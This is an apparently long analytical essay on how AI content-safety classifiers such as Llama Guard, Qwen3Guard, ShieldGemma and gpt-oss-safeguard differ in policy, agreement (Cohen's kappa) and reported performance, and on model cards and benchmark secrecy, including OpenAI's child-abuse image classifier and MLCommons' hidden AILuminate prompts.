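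A shared core doesn't help people who want to prohibit less than it does. Version 0.5 and Llama Guard 4 include prostitution among sex-related crimes, although it is legal in Germany and several other countries. AILuminate 1.0 leaves it out of its examples, which makes the category more suitable as a minimum, but anyone who uses Llama Guard 4 unchanged still gets the older definition. Drug crimes raise a similar difficulty because AILuminate refers to using regulated substances "unlawfully", so advice on buying cannabis could be acceptable in Canada and a violation in Singapore. An annotator has to know which country's law to apply, but AILuminate treats all locations the same way.

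MLCommons has tried to make its tests less American. It commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists. It also asked Masakhane, a group that works on African languages, to study which of those languages were ready for a benchmark. MLCommons says in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that it wants its tests of systems that handle several media to be "globally relevant and culturally grounded". Locally written prompts can reveal slurs and threats that a translated test would miss. But as long as one policy applies everywhere, they don't give local people any say over what counts as a violation.

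One solution is to separate the general rule from the details that depend on local law. The general rule could prohibit demeaning people because of a protected characteristic, and each country or region could publish its own list of those characteristics. Developers in Singapore and California could then share definitions and test prompts on race and religion while openly disagreeing about whether to include sexuality. However, a government could use its local list to deny protection to an unpopular minority, and a classifier that followed the list would then let through abuse of the people who most needed protection.

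## Measuring whether published classifiers agree

If developers are converging on a shared idea of harm, their classifiers should increasingly give the same text the same label. A tester can check this by running two classifiers on the same texts and counting how often they agree. The raw count can mislead when most of the texts are harmless, because two classifiers that seldom flag anything will agree most of the time, even if they never flag the same text.

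### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two classifiers check the same 1,000 chatbot responses. Each flags 150, and they have 80 of these in common.

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| A doesn't flag | 70 | 780 | 850 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

They agree on 860 responses, or 86%. If each had picked its 150 responses at random, both would flag a given response with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and neither would flag it with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. They would therefore agree 74.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 25.5 points that the classifiers actually achieved:

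kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.45

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Here each classifier flags only a little over half of what the other flags, and a kappa of 0.45 reflects this much better than "86% agreement" does.

Kappa also depends on how evenly the labels are split. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two people labelled 1,440 responses. They agreed on whether a response was safe 85.8% of the time, almost the same as in the example, but their kappa was 0.71 because chance agreement was only about 50%. They also recorded which variety of Arabic each response used and agreed 98.1% of the time, but their kappa was just 0.42 because nearly every response was in Modern Standard Arabic. Testers should therefore publish the full table of counts,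 and readers should be careful when comparing kappas from different sets of texts.

One advantage of kappa over F1 is that a classifier can't score well by always giving the same answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models judge records of AI agents' behaviour. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have an F1 of 69, higher than the scores of five real models, but its kappa with the test's labels would be zero.

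### When one classifier flags far more than another

Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard come from different companies and work in different ways, so comparing them is a good test of convergence. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 879 prompts about harms in Bangladesh, such as dowry violence and mobile-payment fraud, and on the 15,822 responses that 18 language models gave to those prompts. Most of the prompts were in Bengali and the rest were in English.

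| | Llama Guard 4 flags | gpt-oss-safeguard flags | Kappa | Highest kappa possible at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 81.5% | 89.1% | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Responses | 15.4% | 62.1% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last column follows from the flag rates. Even if gpt-oss-safeguard had flagged every response that Llama Guard 4 did, the two would still have disagreed on the 46.7% of responses that only gpt-oss-safeguard flagged. Kappa could not have exceeded 0.20, so much of the disagreement on responses comes from gpt-oss-safeguard being far stricter.

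The classifiers flagged similar shares of the prompts but often chose different ones, so strictness can't explain their disagreement on prompts. Some of the disagreement comes from English prompts whose writer claims to be, for example, a university researcher. Llama Guard 4 flagged 51.5% of these and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.2%. When the English requests were direct, Llama Guard 4 flagged 92.5%.

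Islam and colleagues also compared both classifiers with a judge, Claude Opus 4.7, which scored the responses using the researchers' own rules. gpt-oss-safeguard had a kappa of 0.67 with the judge, and Llama Guard 4 had 0.01. The researchers attribute this gap to a difference in threshold, because Llama Guard 4 flagged about as many responses as the judge considered fully harmful. But similar totals don't mean that the same responses were flagged. If Llama Guard 4 had flagged only responses that the judge considered at least partly harmful, its kappa would have been about 0.27. A kappa near zero means that it flagged responses the judge called safe and responses the judge called unsafe at nearly the same rate, so a lower threshold probably wouldn't make it agree with the judge.

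### Qwen3Guard and the "controversial" label

Alibaba's Qwen team found a way to show how much a classifier's score depends on the policy behind the test. Its classifier, Qwen3Guard, labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores on prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis test and OpenAI's moderation set.

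| F1 | Aegis | OpenAI moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard's scores alone are weak evidence, because F1 also depends on the share of violations in each test. Comparing Qwen3Guard's two modes avoids that problem, since the same model classifies the same prompts both times. Switching to loose mode lowers its score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by more than 12 on OpenAI's set. Aegis's labellers evidently treated many borderline prompts as unsafe, while OpenAI's labelled similar ones safe, so no binary classifier with a fixed threshold can match both sets of labels.

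To build the controversial label, the Qwen team split its training data into two halves. It trained two models on one half, giving one of them a larger share of safe examples, which the team had noticed makes a model more permissive. (The report's description of the two models reverses the mix, apparently by mistake.) Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text as controversial if the models disagreed about it. The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger Qwen model to correct errors in the labels.

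"Controversial" therefore means that a text lies between two settings of the same company's classifier. The team did not ask people with different views about each text. The label still seems to capture some real differences in policy, because the mode matters a lot on tests that other companies wrote. But it can only represent disagreement about how strict to be, not about what kind of content is harmful.

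The report gives Qwen3Guard-8B an average F1 of 90.0 over seven English prompt tests, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen. For each test, the team used the better result from Qwen3Guard's two modes, strict and loose. The average would have been 86.2 in strict mode alone or 86.3 in loose mode alone, both below PolyGuard-Qwen's. Choosing the better mode requires knowing the correct answers, which a company doesn't have for its incoming messages. The team also made no similar choice for the rival classifiers, although Llama Guard and ShieldGemma produce probabilities that would let a tester adjust their thresholds.

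A company could still benefit from the two modes by labeling a few hundred of its own messages, seeing which mode fits better, and then measuring performance on a fresh sample. The team's own experiments suggest that being able to choose a mode is the main benefit. A four-billion-parameter version trained without the controversial label averaged 85.8 on the same seven tests, while an early version with the label averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode.

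The Qwen team reports that policies differed more for prompts than for responses. It suggests that some test designers allow a risky prompt because they expect the model to answer it safely, while others want to stop the prompt before it reaches the model. If so, two developers could agree completely about which responses are harmful and still label many prompts differently.

### A test of political content in Chinese

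The report's largest gap in scores is on the Qwen team's own set of 1,412 Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, 862 of which the team labelled harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode and 72.3 in loose mode. Llama Guard 3 had 19.8, which means it caught only about one in nine of the harmful prompts. Flagging every prompt would score 75.8, which is higher than the score of any rival classifier or of Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode.

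Much of this gap must come from differences in policy. Qwen3Guard has a category for deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm. The nearest categories in Llama Guard 3 cover elections and defamation. A classifier that applied Meta's policy perfectly would label many of these prompts safe, and each would count as a failure on the test.

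Llama Guard 3's weaker Chinese probably explains only a little. Its F1 on the prompts in ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set was six or seven points lower when they were translated into Chinese than in English. But a classifier can handle Chinese well and still not recognise the names, events and indirect expressions that matter in Chinese politics. Training may matter too, since PolyGuard-Qwen scored 48.3 while WildGuard scored 17.8. PolyGuard-Qwen's developers built on WildGuard's training data, but added many languages and started from a Qwen model.

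A tester could check whether Llama Guard 3's low score comes from its policy or its training by adding Qwen's definition to the model's list of categories and running the test again. A sharp rise in the score would mean the missing category was the main problem. If the score stayed low, the model's training probably lacked the information or examples needed to apply the definition.

The test also can't show whether Qwen's policy is a good one. The same company wrote the policy, trained the classifier on it and labelled the test, so a high score mainly shows that the classifier learned what its developer intended. If the policy treated legitimate criticism as falsehood, a classifier that blocked such criticism would still score well, so anyone who suspects this would need to look at the prompts and labels.

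### Three classifiers on the same responses

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, compared Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard on 6,920 responses. The responses came from five open-weight models that answered 346 harmful questions, sometimes with the help of Wikipedia articles. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. The two pairs that included ShieldGemma had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. (The paper's overall figure of 0.56 also includes a label for whether each response was accurate, so it doesn't measure agreement among the classifiers alone.)

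The three classifiers flagged similar shares of the responses overall, but the shares were very different within some categories.

| Responses flagged | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
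| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud because none of its four policies covers it. That is a difference in policy, so a company that wants to stop fraud needs another classifier or an additional policy. A missing category can't explain the figures for assault, because Llama Guard 3 covers violent crimes but flagged only about a third as many of these responses as ShieldGemma did. Either Meta defines violent crime more narrowly or one of the classifiers made many mistakes, and flag rates alone don't show which.

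Indira Saravanan and Fraser called a response unsafe if at least two of the three classifiers flagged it. In the fraud category, this usually meant that both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had to flag the response, because ShieldGemma almost always labeled responses "safe". For hate speech, any two of the three could produce an unsafe label. A combined vote should leave out classifiers whose policy doesn't cover the subject.

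The trends across models and conditions were similar whichever classifier was used. A researcher who only wants to know whether adding documents makes a chatbot less safe can probably use any of them. The choice matters far more to a company that uses a classifier to block individual messages.

Even versions of a classifier from the same developer can disagree. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers in *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark based on more than 150 official policies and separate from the PolyGuard classifiers. On violations of rules derived from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2%, the larger Llama Guard 3 model 24.5%, and Llama Guard 4 only 3.4%. Llama Guard 2 and 4 therefore disagreed on at least 56.8% of these violations, although Meta based both on the MLCommons taxonomy. Their F1 scores on cybersecurity were much closer, at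 88.0 and 83.5.

### Scoring rivals under different rules

Developers usually compare a new classifier with older ones when they release it, but they don't all follow the same rules for the comparison. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents a Polish classifier with five categories and describes how other developers handled competing classifiers that used different categories.

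| Classifier being released | Categories that the classifiers apply | Labels that count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | The test's own, inserted into Llama Guard's prompt | The test's |
| ShieldGemma | The test's on some tests, ShieldGemma's on others | The test's |
| Granite Guardian | Each classifier's own | The test's |
| Qwen3Guard | Each classifier's own | The test's |
| Bielik Guard | Each classifier's own | New labels under each classifier's categories |

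Suppose a test treats swearing as unsafe, and a classifier with no profanity category does not flag a profane complaint about traffic. Granite Guardian's rule counts this as a missed violation, while Bielik Guard's rule counts it as correct. Llama Guard's method would include profanity in the classifier's instructions before the test, so the classifier might flag the complaint. The same classifier's reported accuracy could therefore differ from one paper to another.

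Wróbel and colleagues ran their classifier and competing classifiers on 3,000 prompts from Polish users. Annotators then judged every prompt that at least one classifier had flagged, applying each classifier's categories separately. Multiplying 3,000 by a classifier's alert rate and its precision gives the approximate number of prompts it flagged correctly.

| | Prompts flagged | Correct under its own categories | Precision |
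|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.4% |

Wróbel and colleagues argue that the multilingual classifiers' low precision reflects real problems with Polish text, because the annotators used each rival's own definitions. This argument is reasonable, and using those definitions makes the comparison fairer than judging every classifier by Bielik Guard's rules. Qwen3Guard made about as many correct flags as Bielik Guard, but also more than 500 false ones.

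Two things weaken the comparison. The annotators didn't have Llama Guard's training labels, so they may have understood its categories differently from Meta. Nobody labelled the prompts that no classifier flagged, so the study can't measure recall. A classifier can achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases. In another test, which used mostly crime-related prompts, the same version of Bielik Guard had 98.5% precision but only 55.7% recall.

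None of the scoring rules measures how often two classifiers agree. Someone would have to publish each classifier's label for each Polish prompt before anyone could compute kappa for any pair. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) released software that runs several kinds of classifier through the same tests, which makes such labels much easier to produce.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

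Two classifiers may disagree about a text because their policies differ, because one misapplied its policy, or because the text is ambiguous under both policies. A tester can't identify the cause from a single kappa but can do so in two steps.

If both classifiers accept written policies, the tester first gives them the same policy and runs them again. Suppose this resolves 60 of the 140 disagreements in the example with 1,000 responses and creates no new ones. Those 60 came from differences in policy. Five people then independently label each of the remaining 80 responses under the shared policy, without seeing the classifiers' answers. If at least four of them agree on 50 of the responses, then for each of those 50, the classifier that disagrees with them was probably wrong. The other 30 responses, on which the people split three to two, are ambiguous.

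The first step doesn't work for a classifier with fixed categories. The tester can instead ask people to label each disputed text twice, once under each classifier's policy, as Wróbel and colleagues did. If the two policies lead to different labels, both classifiers may have been correct under their own policies.

Before relying on the first step, the tester should check that the classifiers follow the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* measures this for images. It pairs policies that require opposite decisions about the same image and gives credit only when a classifier gets both right, so a classifier that ignores the policy fails every pair. The shared policy should also be short, because gpt-oss-safeguard did badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests once the rules had exceptions. Otherwise, two classifiers given the same policy could disagree because neither can apply it.

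Classifiers still disagree somewhat when their policies nearly match. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system in which language models debate whether a text breaks a policy, also tested existing classifiers on examples that people had labelled under the MLCommons policy. gpt-oss-safeguard, which had that policy in its prompt, was right on 91.9% of the examples, and Llama Guard 4, which Meta had trained on similar categories, was right on 81.5%. The two must have disagreed on at least 10% of the examples, and error probably caused many of those disagreements.

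Pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones can expose a classifier's errors without much argument over policy. For each harmful subcategory, HaloGuard's developers wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. One prompt might ask how to release a toxic gas, and the other about the history of laws against doing so. A classifier that flags both is probably reacting to the words they share.

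Developers often treat a difference in policy as an error in the labels or the classifier. HaloGuard's developers sorted 1,420 apparent failures into 731 wrong labels in the tests, 648 errors by their classifier and 41 controversial cases. They judged these against their own written policy and had no category for labels that were correct under the test's policy but wrong under theirs, which probably describes some of the 731. A similar audit in *CourtGuard* changed a label only when three human auditors agreed, and still changed 14.7% of the labels it examined in BeaverTails and 14.4% in ToxicChat. Its developers acknowledge that many of these changes reflect policy differences or borderline cases.

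The pattern of disagreements can also suggest why annotators disagree. Two of the annotators for Islam and colleagues agreed in 95.1% of 143 cases on whether a prompt was harmful, but in only 51.7% on whether it was culturally authentic. Most of the 69 disagreements about authenticity involved Bengali mixed with English words. Careless mistakes would have been spread more evenly, so the annotators were evidently using different definitions of authentic Bengali.

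People also disagree about ambiguous texts, which limits how much agreement to expect from classifiers. When two people judged whether 300 of the responses in the Bengali study were safe, their kappa was 0.59. It fell to 0.29 when they had to choose among four levels of harm. By comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard's kappa of 0.67 with the automated judge looks good, but Llama Guard 4's 0.01 still looks poor. Any study of agreement between classifiers should also report how much people agree on the same texts.

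Some ambiguity comes from unclear text rather than difficult moral questions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that automated judges mostly agreed when a small language model gave a clear answer, but were inconsistent when the answer was low-quality or hard to interpret. A clearer policy would not help much with garbled text. When people disagree about whether a text is harmful, a developer can publish how opinion is split. Wróbel and colleagues collected seven or eight ratings for each of 6,885 Polish texts and trained Bielik Guard to predict the share of people who would put a text in each category. A company can then decide whether to block a text that half of raters would find hateful.

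Better training can reduce disagreement caused by errors, but not disagreement caused by differences in policy. The coordination game suggests that developers will often have good reasons to keep those differences, so a low kappa that comes mostly from policy may simply mean that two services have different needs.

A high kappa can be misleading too, because many classifiers share training data or descend from the same model. NVIDIA made its Aegis classifiers by fine-tuning Llama Guard, and Opir and PolyGuard were both trained partly on WildGuard's training data. Such classifiers may agree because they inherited the same labels, including the same mistakes, rather than because their developers independently reached the same view. Testers should therefore state which data and models each classifier was built from, and ask people to check a sample of the texts on which the classifiers agree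 as well as those on which they differ.

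## Reporting performance and deciding what to keep confidential

Disagreements between classifiers are easier to investigate when developers publish how well each one works. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for finding images of child sexual abuse. The weights are not public. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations get free access only if they apply and OpenAI approves them. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives such reports. But anyone can read the model card, which includes some unflattering results.

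Llama Guard is nearly the opposite case, since its weights are public but its training labels are not. A developer can therefore report a classifier's performance while restricting the classifier itself, or do the reverse.

### What OpenAI measured

Services find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. Hash matching can't find new images, so services also use classifiers.

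OpenAI (2026) divided its evaluation into offline tests, online tests and trials by partners. The offline tests used a fixed set of labelled images kept out of training. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases for training and testing. The card also covers deduplication, which matters because copies of training images in the test set would inflate the classifier's results. OpenAI reported results separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and by the estimated age, race and sex of the people shown.

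The online test used images that people had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%.

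Precision could equally have risen from 40% to 77%, so a service can't use this comparison to work out how many reviewers it needs. The comparison also doesn't give either tool's recall, since both may have missed the same images.

Three early partners also reported results, but each measured something different.

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
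| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the service acted |
| SafetyKit, a moderation company | The classifier found 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one kind of material |

A service may respond to a violation without a ban, so Invideo AI's 25% doesn't mean that the other three quarters of its flags were wrong. Readers also can't conclude that the classifier worked better for SafetyKit than for fal. To compare the three services, OpenAI would have to ask each for the same measures at the same threshold.

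### Detection by group

The most worrying result in the card is a racial disparity in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an abusive image if the image was tagged as Black.

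An overall figure could have hidden this. If 10% of the test images were tagged as Black and the classifier found 88% of the rest, its overall recall would be 85%.

The gap may be larger or smaller on a real service. The racial tags are estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure differences in appearance. They also say their warning applies only if the test set resembles real cases. If the images in one group were harder to classify for some other reason, such as poor quality, race would explain less of the gap. But OpenAI still needs to find the cause, because the children are less protected whatever it is.

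Other classifiers may have the same problem. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* describes University of Bristol research that found existing detection tools often work less well for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's image database, to perform differently from OpenAI's. Buyers can't check this because the other developers haven't published model cards. A company that switched away from OpenAI's classifier because of the 61.3% figure could end up with a worse one.

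Publishing the gap lets services send more borderline images to human reviewers and lets the organisations that supply training data look for what is missing. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite research showing that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition.

### When violations are rare

Even a classifier with excellent test results can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives ten million images, of which one in 100,000 is abusive. Its classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other images. The table compares its performance on these uploads and on a test set in which half the images are abusive.

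| | Test set | Uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images | 10,000 | 100 |
| Other images | 10,000 | 9,999,900 |
| Abusive images flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Other images flagged | 10 | About 10,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 95 | 2 |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns. But the uploads contain so many harmless images that the 0.1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the abusive ones. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each flagged image, they would need 84 hours to find the 90 abusive images. They would also look at about 10,000 harmless images, many of them probably private family photographs. ROOST credits OpenAI's card with explaining why precision on a test set can differ so much from precision on a real service.

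The service could raise the threshold. If this lowered recall to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.01%, the classifier would flag 80 abusive images and about 1,000 others. Reviewers would have roughly a ninth as many images to check, but the service would miss ten more abusive ones. Raising precision to 50% at 90% recall would require a false positive rate of about nine in a million.

The high precision fal reported is compatible with this calculation, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and abuse may be far more common among its requests. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision would reach 72% if about one image in 350 were abusive.

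The rarity of violations also explains why OpenAI needed more than one kind of test. A service can measure precision on real uploads by checking the images that the classifier flags. Recall is much harder to measure there, because the ten missed images are spread among almost ten million unflagged ones, and reviewers would have to check about a million of those to find one. The service therefore has to measure recall on a test set with many known violations, and precision in real use.

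A useful card would give recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds, so that each service could repeat the calculation with its own share of violations. It should also give the number of harmless images in the test. A developer who tests 10,000 harmless images and sees no false flags can't rule out a rate of 0.01%, which would mean 1,000 false flags in ten million harmless uploads.

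### Why developers hesitate to publish first

According to ROOST, no one had published a model card for a classifier of this kind before OpenAI did. Outsiders had already done some testing. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools* (2023) assessed five prototypes funded by the British government and called itself the first independent, public evaluation of industry's child-protection tools. But the companies whose tools are widely used did not begin publishing results routinely.

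In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, written seven months before OpenAI's release, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) blame a "tragedy of first movers". Nobody wants to publish imperfect results when competitors have published nothing to compare them with. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism and legal liability for admitting that their systems miss abused children.

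A small example shows how one release could change this. Suppose a developer who publishes a card gains 2 points in customers' trust but loses 3 points to bad publicity if no one else has published, 2 if one other developer has, and 1 if two have. The first developer to publish loses a point overall, the second breaks even, and the third gains one. Unless someone goes first despite the loss, none of them publishes, even though they might all be better off if everyone did.

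OpenAI was well placed to publish first because it gives the classifier away. A company that depends on selling one would risk more by publishing a figure like 61.3%. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API account for most of the use that platforms have disclosed. Buyers find it hard to switch, so these suppliers face little pressure to publish. If Thorn or Google responds with its own card, that will be good evidence that OpenAI's release has started to change the norm.

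Rodriguez and colleagues argue that cards can eventually help the field agree on standard metrics. This seems plausible, because a customer who has seen detection rates by race in one card can ask the next supplier for them. But the cards would need shared definitions as well as shared headings. If one developer counts a cartoon as abuse material and another doesn't, their recall figures can't be compared directly. The cards also need to state how a classifier works. François and colleagues describe two main approaches, which are training on confirmed abuse images and combining a nudity detector with an age estimator. The two miss different kinds of material, but buyers usually can't find out which one a supplier uses.

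The best solution would be to run every classifier on the same images. Most developers can't do this themselves, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation such as NCMEC keep a verified test set on a secure server. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back results in a standard format, without seeing the images. OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent benchmarking, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate these tools are. A shared test would also ease developers' fear of going first if all the results were published on the same day.

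### The secret half of AILuminate

MLCommons also tests systems on material their developers can't see, although no law forbids it to publish the prompts in its AILuminate benchmark. It publishes the rules for judging responses and a tenth of its practice prompts. It keeps secret the 12,000 prompts used for official grades and the models that judge the responses.

The official prompts and the judge are confidential because developers could otherwise use them to improve their grades without making their chatbots safer. A developer could use the prompts to train a chatbot to refuse those 12,000 requests and little else. It could also train the chatbot until the judge stopped flagging its responses, which might reward odd phrasing that the judge happens to rate as safe.

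The practice prompts make such tuning easier to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable responses to 1% of the 1,200 public practice prompts and 4% of the official ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large with so many prompts, so the developer probably trained on the practice set.

Test prompts are harder to keep secret when a company hosts its own chatbot, because MLCommons has to send them to the company's servers. MLCommons must then either trust the company not to keep the prompts or replace them regularly. It can test an open-weight model on its own computers, so the developer never receives the prompts.

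But outsiders can't examine the judge. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as several language models fine-tuned to assess responses, with people rating a small share of the responses to check its accuracy. The trial version of the benchmark used an adapted Llama Guard, so outsiders knew much more about how the judging worked.

An inaccurate judge can distort the comparison between chatbots even if it treats them all the same. Suppose it misses 20% of unacceptable responses and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. Chatbot A gives 60 unacceptable responses to the 12,000 prompts and chatbot B gives 120. The judge will flag about 167 responses from A and 215 from B. B gives twice as many unacceptable responses as A but gets only 28% more flags, because most of the flags are false. The distortion grows as chatbots improve, since real violations become rarer while the number of false flags stays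 about the same.

Human checks can catch this if they cover enough responses. If people rate a random 2% of A's responses, they will see 240, including perhaps two false flags. Two is too few to estimate the judge's error rate for A, let alone for each of the 12 hazards. Across 20 chatbots, they would see 4,800 responses and about 48 false flags, which is enough for a rough overall estimate but not to show whether the judge wrongly flagged one company's style of writing unusually often.

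Keeping the judge secret also requires people to trust whoever runs it. Employees of Google, Meta and Cohere helped write the benchmark, and all three companies make chatbots that it could grade. A company that receives a poor grade has an obvious reason to ask who saw the confidential material. This doesn't mean anyone has misused the official prompts, and a benchmark written without the industry might have been less practical.

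The standard deserves some trust, though more for its protection against tuning than for the exact meaning of its grades. MLCommons could earn more trust without revealing what needs to stay secret. It could let an independent institute examine the judge under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the judge's error rates for each hazard and each group of systems. It could also retire a tenth of the official prompts every year and publish them with the responses and the judge's decisions. Anyone could then check those decisions against the rules, which are already public.

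### Why cryptography can be more open

The strongest case for publishing everything comes from cryptography. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers publish their schemes and invite others to break them. A scheme becomes trusted after surviving years of attack, and a company that asks customers to rely on a secret method usually arouses suspicion.

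HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, and publishing the attack prevented a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

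François and colleagues apply similar reasoning to child safety. They argue that hiding a classifier's weaknesses doesn't keep children safe, since adversaries will find them anyway. They recommend "defence in depth", meaning several independent safeguards, so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. This is a good argument for publishing error rates. A service that knows recall is lower for one group can plan its reviews accordingly, but an abuser can't learn from the recall figure how to get a particular image past the classifier.

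It is a weaker argument for publishing the weights. A public classifier also lets adversaries practise on it in private. Its developer can't recall it, whereas the designers of a cryptographic scheme can withdraw it without harming users if someone breaks it before deployment. For abuse images, OpenAI seems right to publish the card but control access to the classifier. For ordinary text moderation, where a missed message usually does less harm, the benefits of letting anyone run and study the classifier will often outweigh the risks.

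Kerckhoffs's principle also allows one secret, the key, because users can replace it if it leaks. AILuminate's official prompts are like the key, since MLCommons can write new ones. The judge is more like the cipher's design. If the benchmark works only while nobody understands the judge, a leak would do lasting damage, so MLCommons should at least plan how the benchmark would work after a leak.

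The biggest difference is that cryptographers agree on what counts as a break. If a designer claims that forging a signature takes 2^128 steps, someone who finds a way to do it in 2^64 has refuted the claim, and experts anywhere can check the mathematics. They don't need to share the attacker's values or know anything about the scheme's users.

If someone shows that a safety classifier allowed a crude joke about a religion, the developer may reply that its policy permits such jokes. It may also argue that the test's labels are wrong, as HaloGuard's developers often did. Even an undisputed error doesn't refute a claim of 90% recall, which allows the classifier to miss one harmful item in ten. Public attacks on a classifier can therefore produce a long list of examples without any agreement that it has failed.

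Anyone can test a text moderation classifier, but people often dispute the right answers, so developers first need to agree on what they are testing. People agree much more about images of child sexual abuse, but the law rightly prevents the public from testing classifiers on them. The secure server that François and colleagues propose would make it possible to test classifiers on these images.

A developer could make claims about a classifier easier to refute by publishing the policy, the method for collecting and labelling test examples, and a minimum recall and maximum false positive rate. Outsiders could then collect new examples by the same method. Suppose the developer claims at least 90% recall, but the classifier catches only 800 of 1,000 new violations. Chance could not reasonably explain that shortfall in a sample that large, so the developer would have to correct the claim or the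 classifier. Critics and developers could then separate disputes about the classifier's performance from disputes about whether the policy is good, which this test would not settle.

### How model cards spread

Model cards are a reporting practice that became common without any law requiring it. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in 2019. Hugging Face now hosts more than two million models, and François and colleagues report that most have some documentation of this kind. They attribute this partly to competition, since developers choosing among hundreds of similar models preferred those with reliable information. Child-safety classifiers had few suppliers, so there was little competitive pressure to document them.

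Model cards have become common, but many leave out much of the information they are meant to contain. In 2024, Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face in *What's documented in AI?*. Developers were most likely to fill in the section on training and least likely to fill in those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Buyers most need the sections on limitations and evaluation to judge whether a model is safe. Developers already know how they trained a model, so describing it takes little effort, whereas evaluation takes additional work and may produce embarrassing results.

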